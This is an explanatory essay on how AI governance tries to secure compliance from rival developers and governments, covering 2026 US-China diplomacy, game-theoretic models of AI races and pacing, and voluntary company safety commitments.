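# How AI governance seeks compliance from companies and governments whose aims conflict

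## The parties, their aims and what compliance means

AI governance is the set of laws, promises, institutions and agreements by which governments and companies try to steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. It is hardest for the most capable models. Some people fear that criminals or hostile states will misuse these models, above all for cyberattacks, and that the models may become difficult to control. A rule that lowers these risks has to cover competing companies and rival governments, and no authority has power over all of them. Each also wants things besides safety, such as profit, military security, growth or independence from foreign suppliers.

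### The parties

Frontier developers, also called labs, are the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Most of the leading ones, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, are American-owned, while DeepSeek is Chinese. They make money by selling their models, so delay costs them revenue, yet the heads of several of them warn that the technology is dangerous. Anthropic explains its own position, in a passage Lawfare reproduces, as a "calculated bet" that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have developers who care about safety at the frontier than to leave it to those who care less. Someone who believes this has a reason to support rules and also a reason not to fall behind while waiting for them. The belief also suits a company that profits from being at the frontier, and an outsider can't easily tell how much of the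 company's conduct comes from the belief and how much from the profit.

Developers depend on chip suppliers, of which the California company Nvidia is the most important. A supplier gains from the widest possible market. According to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, favoured selling American chips to China, but the US government was divided. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also favoured the sales, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took a harder line.

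Most of the computing power is in the United States and China. A United Nations scientific panel reported in July 2026 that the United States has roughly 75% of the capacity of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China roughly 15% (cited in Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). A limit on training that both countries rejected would leave out about 90% of that capacity, however many other governments signed it.

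The European Union has little of the hardware but a large market, and it uses access to that market as leverage. Its AI Act puts legal duties on companies that sell there. Most other states have neither frontier developers nor a market of that size, and their main fear is being excluded. Before the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, the organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help with skills, infrastructure and public services) first, while most other groups ranked safety first.

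Civil society is one of those other groups, made up of universities, research institutes, campaigners and professional bodies. They cannot give orders to anyone, but they can investigate, publish, sue and influence voters. In the United States they can draw on public unease about AI. IBTimes UK's *Bill O'Reilly Says Trump Is 'Not Scared' of AI* (2026) reports that 64% of the 2,140 adults in an AP-NORC survey in late September 2026 thought AI was developing too quickly. The poll did not establish which rules those people would accept.

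### The instruments

The means of binding these parties run from a promise to a treaty.

- A voluntary commitment is a public promise with no legal penalty of its own for breaking it. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of leading technology companies agreed on voluntary safety standards that include independent audits.
- A government can offer a voluntary procedure of its own. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, invites developers to give federal agencies up to 30 days of access to certain models before release, and expressly disclaims any licensing requirement.
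- A government can also use its powers as a buyer or as a gatekeeper for exports. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. Here the pressure runs against a developer's own restrictions.
- A statute binds every company within its reach, willing or not, and courts or regulators can punish a breach. The AI Act is the main example for frontier models.
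- Governments make political declarations to one another, which carry no legal force. The declaration behind Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths, is one; it had 24 signatories by the end of June 2026.
- A treaty binds states under international law, though only those that join, and it relies on the other members for enforcement. Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement in Shanghai in July 2026 to found a World AI Cooperation Organization, a Chinese proposal.

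A company must follow a statute unless it leaves the market, but a state can avoid a treaty by not signing it. Within a country, the first difficulty is therefore usually getting companies to obey, while between countries it is getting states to join.

### Participation, compliance and effectiveness

Participation means joining an agreement or signing a commitment. Compliance means doing what a rule requires, whether one has accepted the rule or, in the case of a statute, is covered by it. Effectiveness is the change in behaviour or risk that a rule causes. News reports tend to treat the three as the same, because a signing is easier to show than a change in risk.

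An agreement can have full participation and full compliance without changing what anyone does. In an invented case, all six developers sign a pledge that for one year none of them will train a model with more than 10²⁹ arithmetic operations unless an outside auditor has approved the safety plan. Each developer could perform only about 3 × 10²⁸ operations that year using all the computers it owns. In December an inspector confirms that all six complied, though none of them did anything differently because of the pledge.

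The second pledge lowers the threshold to 10²⁸, so that it covers the runs the companies were planning. Two of the six refuse to sign, and one of the four that do sign quietly trains a large model without an audit. Only this pledge has done any good, because three companies now submit to audits they would otherwise have skipped. Yet it looks worse than the first on both of the easy measures, since participation has dropped to two thirds and compliance among the signatories to three quarters. It could also have negative effectiveness, raising risk overall, if customers move to the two companies that stayed out.

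Measuring a rule's effect means comparing what happened with what would have happened without the rule, which nobody observes. Executive Order 14409 illustrates the difficulty. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models, had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI from 2024. It announced agreements on testing before release with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, weeks before Trump signed the order. Tanner and colleagues find it unclear whether the order's access scheme will connect to that testing or run alongside it. A developer that was already opening its models to government testers can comply fully with the order and change very little.

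The same doubt applies to a November 2026 understanding between Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. Bessent announced that both sides had agreed not to launch any major military operation without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. More than a week later, neither government had explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). If neither military had planned to let machines make such decisions, both can comply indefinitely without changing anything. The statement might still matter if one of them later wanted to let machines decide.

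### Five conflicts between goods

Rules for AI are hard to design partly because of bad behaviour, but also because the parties often have other worthwhile aims that they cannot fully meet at the same time as safety. Five such conflicts recur.

Safety conflicts with keeping a lead because testing takes time, and a country or company that takes that time may lose its place to one that does not. On 26 September 2026, at the end of a summit with Xi in Washington, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", because it was ahead of China and meant to stay there. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, by CBS News, also reports his estimate that the lead was at least a year, perhaps a year and a half, or two years according to some. A country that far ahead could spend some months on caution and still be in front, if it trusted the estimate and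 knew that its rival would not speed up in the meantime.

On the same occasion, Trump touched on a second conflict, between openness to inspection and secrecy: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." An inspector who can confirm that a developer is complying with a limit may also learn how its models work, which puts both commercial and military secrets at risk. Refusing inspection protects those secrets but leaves the other side guessing, and governments tend to assume the worst about a rival's weapons when they can't check.

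Wide access to AI spreads its benefits in medicine, schooling and business, but also the means of doing harm. In Geneva in July 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for locked-in access for developing countries. On 16 November that year, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers to stop Chinese firms from renting abroad what they could not buy. But a data centre in a third country can serve both Chinese firms and developing countries, so a rule that shuts out the firms may well burden those countries too.

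Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, is an obstacle for AI developers who want to slow down together, even if they are willing to set aside their rivalry. It restrains rivals from agreeing to limit output or delay products, because such agreements usually lead to higher prices and worse goods for customers. A joint pause in AI development would look much like one of these agreements. After Anthropic raised the possibility of a coordinated and verified pause, Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, dated 29 June 2026, that antitrust law might prevent one. A company that pauses alone avoids this problem because it makes no agreement, but it alone bears the disadvantages of pausing.

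The last conflict is about timing. Early rules may rest on wrong guesses about where the danger lies and may burden small firms that pose none, while late rules may arrive after the harm. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, argues for moving quickly. He observes that in four years AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies, while political institutions moved at their usual pace. David Sacks, whom Trump had earlier charged with preparing a federal AI law, mocked Amodei's approach in August 2026 as a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences and are known for long queues. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'*, replies that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation. That is true, but many of them change slowly enough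 for a regulator to keep up, and whether one can keep up with AI is in doubt. The EU has moved some way towards Sacks's position by delaying the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems for 16 months.

### What Washington and Beijing say they want

Bessent gave the fullest statement of American aims on 10 November 2026, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York, a week before Trump's third meeting of the year with Xi. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said that a new dialogue between the two governments on "superintelligence", the administration's preferred word for AI, should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command,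 and to alert each other directly to serious incidents. He also said that the two countries' interests would not always coincide and that Americans should "harbor no illusions" about their differences.

Nothing on that list requires either country to build less capable models or to build them later. Bessent explained why ten days afterwards, when he told CNBC that American labs had to keep their technological lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models already in use for cyberattacks. On this view the lead is a safety measure, so people who hold the view will take a request to slow down as a request to become less safe.

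Trump's remarks on AI shifted over the autumn. In September he called warnings of an AI takeover a "hoax". In his first sit-down interview after the Republicans' heavy defeat in the midterm elections, broadcast on 8 November, he told the columnist Ross Douthat, "I don't mind guardrails" (CBS News, *60 Minutes Transcript*, 2026). But he objected to any that would leave the US in "a deep second position" in its race with China (The Indian Express, *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed*), which he said had none (Financial Express, *'China has no guardrails'*). Douthat objected that China had the guardrails of a totalitarian state, and Trump answered that whatever Xi says there is law (Lautier, *Trump veut bien des garde-fous pour l'IA*). Lautier concludes drily that Trump accepts only unwritten guardrails, noting that in December 2025 he had ordered the Justice Department to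 challenge US states' AI laws.

On 20 November, after returning from the meeting in Shenzhen, Trump announced that he and Xi had agreed to set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ reports that he did not say what they would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. The tone has changed since September, but the change commits the United States to nothing so far. The elections at home could explain it as well as a change of mind about the risk could.

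China's foreign ministry objected on 14 September 2026 to calls to slow AI development. Two days earlier, Amodei had called on developers to practise pacing, which means advancing capabilities more slowly than they could so that safety work can keep up. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI had agreed with him. The ministry's spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, replied that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, and that all parties should promote development that is open, inclusive and for the good of all. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) gives the official English wording. An editorial in the state-backed newspaper Global Times, quoted in Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*, was blunter, describing Amodei's real agenda as an attempt to curb China's AI and shut the country out of global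 governance.

That charge has some basis. Amodei wants independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination among developers on safety standards and more international cooperation. He also argues that the United States should keep its lead, and asks for tighter controls on exports of advanced AI technology to China, according to NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call*. From Beijing's perspective, this plan would have everyone proceed carefully while China stays behind.

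China rejects a slowdown in AI, but it doesn't reject safety. Mint, which notes that Beijing treats AI as a means to growth and national power, also reports that China's cyberspace regulator has issued an updated AI safety framework. The framework warns that AI could make cyberattacks easier to scale and calls for monitoring whether the technology might outrun human control. It doesn't prove enforcement, but Trump's "no guardrails" goes too far. When Xi met Trump on 19 November, he called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and to ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). China also wants a share in writing the rules. Dawn's *China's Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit* (2025) reports Xi saying that the new organisation in Shanghai could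 set governance rules and make AI a "public good for the international community". It also notes that Washington rejected efforts to regulate AI through international bodies.

Governments made these statements in public, to voters and to each other, so they are weak evidence of what governments would accept in a negotiation. In these statements, their positions overlap on human control, on warning each other of incidents and perhaps on methods of testing, but not yet on slowing AI development.

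### Cheating and weighing

Two parties can break the same rule for very different reasons. One wants the advantage of breaking it while others keep it, and the other judges that some other good matters more in that case. A remedy that works on the first may fail on the second or make things worse.

The cheat is the simpler case. Suppose a developer has promised an outside safety test before each release, and skipping one would gain it $50 million in earlier sales. If inspectors catch one such breach in four, cheating is profitable on average unless the penalty is at least $200 million. The rule-maker can raise the penalty or improve detection. If inspectors catch every second breach, a $100 million penalty is enough. Nothing of value is lost when the penalty works, since only the cheat had a stake in the extra sales. Honest competitors also benefit, because the cheat can no longer undercut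 them.

Suppose a government has agreed to hold back models with strong hacking skills until outside testers have finished with them. During the tests, attackers shut down its hospitals. The government gives the model to the engineers trying to restore them before the tests are finished, and says so publicly. Better detection wouldn't help, because the government has already disclosed the breach. A fine of $200 million will matter little to it compared with patients' lives, and a penalty heavy enough to stop it would prevent something that the other signatories might have done too. A government that foresees such a case and the punishment may also refuse to sign, so heavier penalties can improve compliance among signatories but reduce participation.

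Other tools fit this case better. An exception can allow the emergency use but limit it, with notice to the other parties within a day, a short list of users and an expiry date. Compensation can supply the missing good in another way. For example, the other signatories might promise to lend a tested model to any member under attack. Sequencing changes the order or timing of the duties so that a party can secure one good before giving up the other. These tools seem to suit several of the real conflicts. A legal exemption could let developers agree on a pause without breaking competition law. Guaranteed access, as Guterres proposes, could compensate states that accept limits on what they may build or buy. The EU's deferral is an example of sequencing.

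Exceptions, compensation and sequencing all have drawbacks. Parties will stretch exceptions beyond their intended scope, and compensating them can encourage them to threaten to leave. Sequencing leaves the risk unchanged until the later steps take effect.

In both kinds of breach, a party compares what it gains with what it expects to pay, and the hospitals only put a larger number in place of the $50 million. An economist might therefore object that the two kinds are really one. But the other parties regard the gains differently. They do not accept a rival's market share as a reason to break the rule, but they would accept the hospitals, so they can write an exception for hospitals without giving up the rule's purpose.

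Some breaches fit neither description because the party cannot do what it promised. After the midterm elections gave both chambers of Congress to the Democrats, the research economist Guo Shan told CNA, for *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, that Trump had less room to carry out whatever he had promised Xi. Punishing a government may do little when its own legislature blocks compliance.

It is hard in practice to tell cheats from other parties, because every cheat has a motive to cite national security or the public good. Concealment is a clue, but a poor one for states, because a government that sincerely fears its rival will often act in secret too. A better test is to offer the party the security or public benefit it cites by another means and see whether it accepts. For example, Trump says he does not want to end up far behind China. If China accepted the same limits and the United States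 could check that it kept them, a government moved only by that fear would no longer have a reason to refuse, while one that wanted the lead for its own sake would still refuse.

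## Why developers race when all would gain from restraint

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that he thought he would favour a pause in AI development if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from this exchange because both men described an outcome they would like better than the race they were in. An offer to pause if everyone else does requires nothing of a company while any competitor refuses. But even if both men meant it, their companies could still have good reason to keep racing. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has two standard accounts of how that happens, and they call for different remedies.

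### Two games

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose between restraint and racing. The first number in each cell of the table is the outcome's value to A, and the second is its value to B.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) rejects the view that a country should race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the best humans at every mental task. The paper illustrates that view with payoffs for two rivals, A and B. If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and nothing by holding back. A should therefore race whatever it expects B to do, and the same reasoning applies to B. Both end up with 2, when each would have got 3 if both had held back.

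Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two suspects who would both do better by keeping silent but who each gain by informing on the other. Trust does not help, because A gains most from racing when it is certain that B will hold back. The solution is to change the payoffs. A fine of more than 2 for racing makes restraint the better choice whatever the other developer does. With a fine of only 1.5, each developer does best by doing whatever the other does. Racing against a rival that holds back is then worth 2.5, less than the 3 from holding back too, but racing against a rival that races is worth 0.5, more than the zero from holding back alone.

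That is the pattern of the stag hunt. The hunters can bring down a stag only if all of them keep their posts, while any one of them can leave and catch a hare alone. A simple version for two developers looks like this:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 2, 2 |

Two developers may both race even when neither would gain by racing against a restrained rival, because neither wants to be the only one holding back. Suppose holding back is worth 3 to developer A if B also holds back and 0 if B races, while racing is worth 2 either way. If A puts the probability of B's restraint at p, holding back is worth 3p on average, so A holds back only if p is above two thirds. Assurance, such as an inspector's report that B has slowed down, can then persuade A to hold back without a fine. In a prisoner's dilemma, the same report would give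 A a reason to race, because A gains most by racing while B holds back.

It is hard to say which game real developers are in, because the payoffs depend on disputed beliefs. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who stress that only the order of their numbers matters, argue that catastrophic risks reduce the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1. That leaves the dilemma in place, since 1 is still better than 0. They also question the payoff for racing alone. Those who favour a race expect the winner to gain a "decisive strategic advantage", enough power to dominate everyone else, but this may require a very large lead, and a rival that falls behind can steal the leader's model, copy it by training on its answers or sabotage its data centres. If these obstacles lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to below 3, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also leave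 open the possibility that mutual racing is likely enough to end in human extinction to be worse than losing. A developer that is sure its rival will race would then do better to hold back.

### The first race model

The formal argument about AI races goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team starts with a random capability c between 0 and a maximum μ, then chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

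Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that reduces its safety level s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth se to it. But it also adds a risk of ε in the one case out of n that it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en), with s capped at 1. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning no team can do better by changing only its own choice. Safety falls as enmity e or the number of teams n grows. It rises with μ, because reducing safety gains a team less when skill counts for more.

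Armstrong and colleagues then let the teams know more. With μ = 1, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams, e = 1** | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| **Two teams, e = 0.5** | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| **Five teams, e = 1** | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In every row of the table, teams are safest when they have no information about capabilities. Without that information, two teams at full enmity both choose a safety level of one half. When they know each other's capabilities, the stronger team can be only as careful as its lead allows, and its lead averages one third. A team that is far ahead is more careful than it would be without this information, but one that is barely ahead drops nearly all its precautions. Whether it is worse for teams to know only their own strength or everyone's depends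 on enmity, as the middle row shows.

The information in the model concerns how strong the rivals are. The teams choose their level of safety once, at the same moment, so no team can watch another's conduct and respond to it. The result is therefore a reason to be wary of publishing a detailed ranking of unreleased models, but it has no direct bearing on an inspector who reports only whether a developer has kept to a limit.

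### What makes cooperation easier

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), all writing from OpenAI, replied in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that developers and governments can change the conditions of the race. They argued that drug companies, which also gain from being early to market, do not compete by dropping safety tests because regulators, courts and customers make them bear much of the cost of unsafe products. AI developers faced weaker pressure, partly because customers could not judge how safe a model was and partly because the harm might fall on people other than the customers.

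Besides trust itself, Askell and colleagues identify four things that make cooperation more likely, one for each payoff in the tables above. In the stag hunt, a change of one point in any of them cuts the trust that a developer needs from two thirds to one half:

- Mutual restraint becomes worth more (3 rises to 4), for example through joint safety research whose results everyone can use.
- Holding back alone costs less (0 rises to 1), for example because openness lets a careful developer find out early that a rival has broken away.
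- Racing alone gains less (2 falls to 1), for example through fines or liability for damage.
- Mutual racing becomes worse (2 falls to 1), or developers learn that it was always worse than they thought.

None of these changes is enough by itself in the prisoner's dilemma, where racing would still be at least as good as restraint however much a developer trusted its rivals. The stag hunt is easier to solve, and repetition can make a prisoner's dilemma more like it. A developer that expects to face the same rivals next year has to weigh this year's gain from racing against their retaliation. But Askell and colleagues warn that very fast progress weakens this effect, because if one leap can decide the race, rivals have no later round in which to retaliate.

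They also admit that their two-way choice is too simple. A developer can invest a little or a lot in safety, or neglect it by accident, and two developers can disagree about what they agreed to. Each of these could start a round of retaliation over an unintended breach. Being first also may not be worth much, since latecomers in many industries have profited by learning from the leader.

They compare two American schemes for industry self-regulation. The nuclear industry's inspection body generally has a better reputation than the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, and they suggest this may be because a government regulator can punish nuclear operators who ignore the inspection body. If so, the nuclear scheme owes some of its success to the threat of punishment, which changes operators' payoffs, as well as to assurance.

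### When pacing pays

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), written after the September calls for pacing, analyzes how the race changes when firms choose repeatedly. In the model, each of two firms can change its speed of development at any moment, from zero (a pause) to one (racing). A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and of the institutions that manage AI, rises at a fixed speed g between zero and one. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, both firms face a risk of disaster per unit of time, called the hazard, which can grow with the distance from the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Pausing above the threshold does not remove the danger at once, because existing models remain too capable for current safeguards.

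Until then, a firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's, where α is larger than β. The firms discount future profits at rate r, which is larger than α − β. Suppose that they start level with each other and with the safety threshold. If both pace, capability rises at speed g, profits grow at g(α − β), and there is no hazard. For each unit of present yearly profit, the whole future is then worth

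1 / (r − g(α − β)).

If both race, profits grow at the full rate α − β, but a disaster may end them. Fudenberg and Koh sum up the danger in an "effective hazard", here h, which is the constant hazard that would make racing worth exactly as much as it is under the real, possibly rising one. Racing is then worth

1 / (r + h − (α − β)).

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when r − g(α − β) ≤ r + h − (α − β), which simplifies to h ≥ (1 − g)(α − β). The hazard that joint pacing avoids, h, must be at least as large as the profit growth that the firms give up by slowing down, (1 − g)(α − β).

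With invented yearly figures of r = 0.3, α − β = 0.2 and g = 0.5, the cutoff hazard is 0.1 and pacing is worth 5. Racing is worth 6.67 at a hazard of 0.05 and 4 at a hazard of 0.15. At 0.05, then, both firms prefer to race, although the chance of disaster within ten years is about 39%. They accept that risk because in the model they lose only profit in a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that cared about the wider losses would be more willing to pace. Below the cutoff, the race is therefore not a failure of cooperation, and if the public wants the firms to slow down, somebody has to change their payoffs.

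At 0.15 both firms would earn more by pacing together. But each firm controls only its own speed, so pacing is an equilibrium only if the firms plan to respond when one breaks away. For example, both could pace until either one races, and then both race forever. A firm that broke away would give up a future worth 5 for one worth 4, and it would gain no lead because its rival reacts immediately. When such responses are available, pacing becomes an equilibrium at the same cutoff at which it becomes jointly worthwhile.

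But racing does not stop being an equilibrium there. When both firms slow down, each loses α on its own progress and gets β back because its rival's progress slows too. A leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing loses the full α. It will do so only if the hazard is above (1 − g)α. If α is 0.4 and β is 0.2, the three regions are:

| Effective hazard | In the example | What can last |
|---|---|---|
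| below (1 − g)(α − β) | below 0.1 | only racing |
| from (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α | 0.1 to 0.2 | racing or pacing |
| above (1 − g)α | above 0.2 | only pacing |

The middle region is a stag hunt. Both firms prefer pacing, but each will race if it expects the other to, and the payoffs don't determine what each will expect. An agreement without penalties could do real good there, provided the firms can see whether it is working.

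If capability is already far above the threshold, a pause means a long wait during which profits stay flat and the hazard remains. With the example's figures and a constant hazard of 0.15, both firms would rather race than pause if safety work needed more than about a year to catch up. Faster safety work widens the range in which pacing can last. For example, raising g from 0.5 to 0.75 halves the lower cutoff to 0.05.

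### Hidden capabilities

So far, the model has assumed that each firm sees its rival's progress immediately. But real developers train models and use them internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a lag L, during which a new capability is hidden from the rival and produces neither profit nor danger. A firm can now race in secret while its rival, seeing only released models, continues to pace. By the time the rival finds out, the cheat has a lead of (1 − g)L, which it keeps even if both race from then on. In the example, a three-year lag makes the cheat's profits about 35% higher than in a level race, as long as the disaster hasn't occurred.

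In the middle region, pacing can therefore last only if the lag is short enough. At a hazard of 0.15, the example's firms can tolerate a lag of about three years. At 0.11, just above the lower cutoff, they can tolerate only about six months, because pacing is then barely better than racing and a small lead is enough to tempt a firm to race. Above the upper cutoff, pacing lasts whatever the lag. These durations come from invented figures and are not predictions about real companies, but they show that firms need inspection most when they gain least from an agreement. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators who follow a developer's unreleased models could shorten the lag. They assume that an unreleased model is harmless, which is optimistic. If the model can do damage inside the company, the rival is in danger before it knows it has to respond.

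Quicker detection does not always help firms stop racing. *Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, models two firms that can never restart once they stop. Each fears that its rival may be a type that never stops. The firms can stop together on an agreed date, or one can stop first and hope that the other follows. Quick detection makes it safer to stop first, because a rival willing to stop will soon follow. But it also means that a firm loses less by ignoring the agreed date and racing on until it has proof that the other has stopped.

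In the numerical example, the firms put the chance that a rival is reasonable at about 8%. The agreed stop collapses when the average delay in detection falls below about 2.3 periods, but stopping first becomes worthwhile only below about 0.6. Between those values, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. When trust is that low, a modest improvement in monitoring could do harm unless something else holds the firms to the agreed date.

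### Where the assumptions strain

There are more than two frontier developers. One result in *Racing to Ruin* extends to larger groups if everyone sees every stop immediately, because each firm that stops knows that the rest will see it, and so on down to the last. Otherwise, the more developers there are, the harder it is for each to be sure that all the others will hold back. Suppose that six developers play the stag hunt and that restraint pays only if all six hold back. If a developer is 90% sure of each of its five rivals, independently, it can be only 59% sure that all five will hold back. That is below the two thirds it needs, so it races.

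The firms in these models also know the risk and agree on it. Suppose instead that A believes the hazard is 0.05 and B believes it is 0.15. B wants an agreement to pace, but A thinks racing is worth 6.67 and pacing only 5. Even if B opened every laboratory to inspection, A would not change its mind, because it trusts B but doubts the danger is that high. Better evidence about the danger might persuade A to pace, but otherwise only a penalty or a reward would.

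The example also assumes that the threshold rises at the same speed whatever the firms do. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report the argument that safety researchers need the most capable models, both to study and to use as assistants. If that is right, slower capability growth means slower safety work. Pacing would be worth 4 in the example if it cut g from 0.5 to 0.25, no more than racing at a hazard of 0.15. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have only half as long to work with the models at each level. Both effects are probably real, and the case for pacing is much stronger if safety work is short of time than if it is short of capable models.

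The assumption that a disaster is equally bad for everyone may be the weakest. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that Armstrong and colleagues make this assumption in their model, and Fudenberg and Koh make it too. Many of the harms feared from AI would leave the developer in business. If a model helps criminals shut down a hospital, the patients bear most of the loss, and the developer's own risk hardly changes unless a court or regulator makes the developer pay for the harm. Even then, as Askell and colleagues observe, a company can't pay more than it has, so it may give too little weight to the largest disasters.

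Shared danger may also fail to deter developers because they would suffer the loss whoever deployed first. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which players deploy early, however large the catastrophe would be, because each fears coming second. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, a greater hazard strengthens the case for slowing down, because a firm that does so can induce its rival to do the same. A frightening forecast may therefore restrain only developers who expect others to match their restraint.

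Armstrong and colleagues leave out teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory. Few company heads are likely to feel that way about another company, but governments may come closer to feeling that way about a hostile state. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to the United States and China. The distance between their two cutoffs is (1 − g)β, where β measures how much a rival's progress hurts. If β rises from 0.2 to 0.3 in the example while α stays at 0.4, the lower cutoff falls from 0.1 to 0.05 and the upper one remains at 0.2. The more each rival's progress hurts the other, the lower the risk at which both would gain from pacing, and the wider the range of risks at which mutual suspicion alone can keep them racing.

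## Company promises and how they have been kept

A public promise is the easiest way to change the payoffs of a race, because it needs no statute, treaty or regulator. If a developer breaks its promise, its staff, customers and critics can hold that against it. Suppose a developer that broke its promise would lose recruits and sales worth 1.5 points in the prisoner's dilemma above. The promise then works like the fine of 1.5 and turns the dilemma into a stag hunt. But a developer loses nothing from a breach that nobody notices, so if outsiders detect only half of all breaches, the expected loss falls to 0.75. Racing against a restrained rival is then worth 3.25 and holding back is worth 3, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma again.

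### How a promise can bind

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He has sometimes seen customers and the press have a similar effect. He calls this a "race to the top" and concedes that it works best for the company in the lead, which also speeds up the whole field by leading.

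The evidence for this is one chief executive's experience. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz likes the practice but notes that a candidate who wants a job at Anthropic has a reason to praise its principles. Other companies may then overestimate how much recruits care about principles.

Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht argued in July 2024 that investors who pay for billion-dollar training runs would not tolerate safety promises that cut into returns, so companies would drop the promises once they became inconvenient. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher thinks events have proved them right. She writes for The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to developers' safety policies.

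The possibility of legislation underlies these voluntary promises. A company can hope that good behaviour will persuade legislators to wait, and legislators can use the time to learn which rules are workable. Voluntary measures also let companies try different methods without worrying mainly about lawsuits. But the threat of legislation has to be credible, and it weakens when a government makes clear that it does not want to legislate.

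### From the 2023 commitments to the Accord

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined in September and Apple in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists the commitments. The companies promised to have insiders and outsiders test their models for dangerous abilities, and to share what they learned about risks with governments and each other. They also promised to protect their model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, from theft, and to reward outsiders who reported security flaws. Finally, they agreed to mark AI-made content, publish their models' abilities and limits, research risks to society, and work on problems such as climate change and cancer.

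The first version of the companies' commitments to the White House applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company content to stay behind the leaders had promised very little. In September the White House changed the threshold to the signatory's own most powerful model. The companies were to keep the commitments until regulation covered the same issues. The commitments stayed in place even after Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI.

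At a summit in Seoul in 2024, the major American developers made a more specific promise. Each would maintain and follow a safety framework that set thresholds of risk and the measures it would take when a model crossed them. OpenAI calls its version the Preparedness Framework, Anthropic has its Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google and xAI have similar documents. If a model has a specified capability, the company adds specified safeguards or holds the model back. People who disagree about how soon danger will arrive can still agree on such a rule, since it requires little of companies until the danger is near. The weakness is that each company chooses the thresholds, runs the tests and interprets the results.

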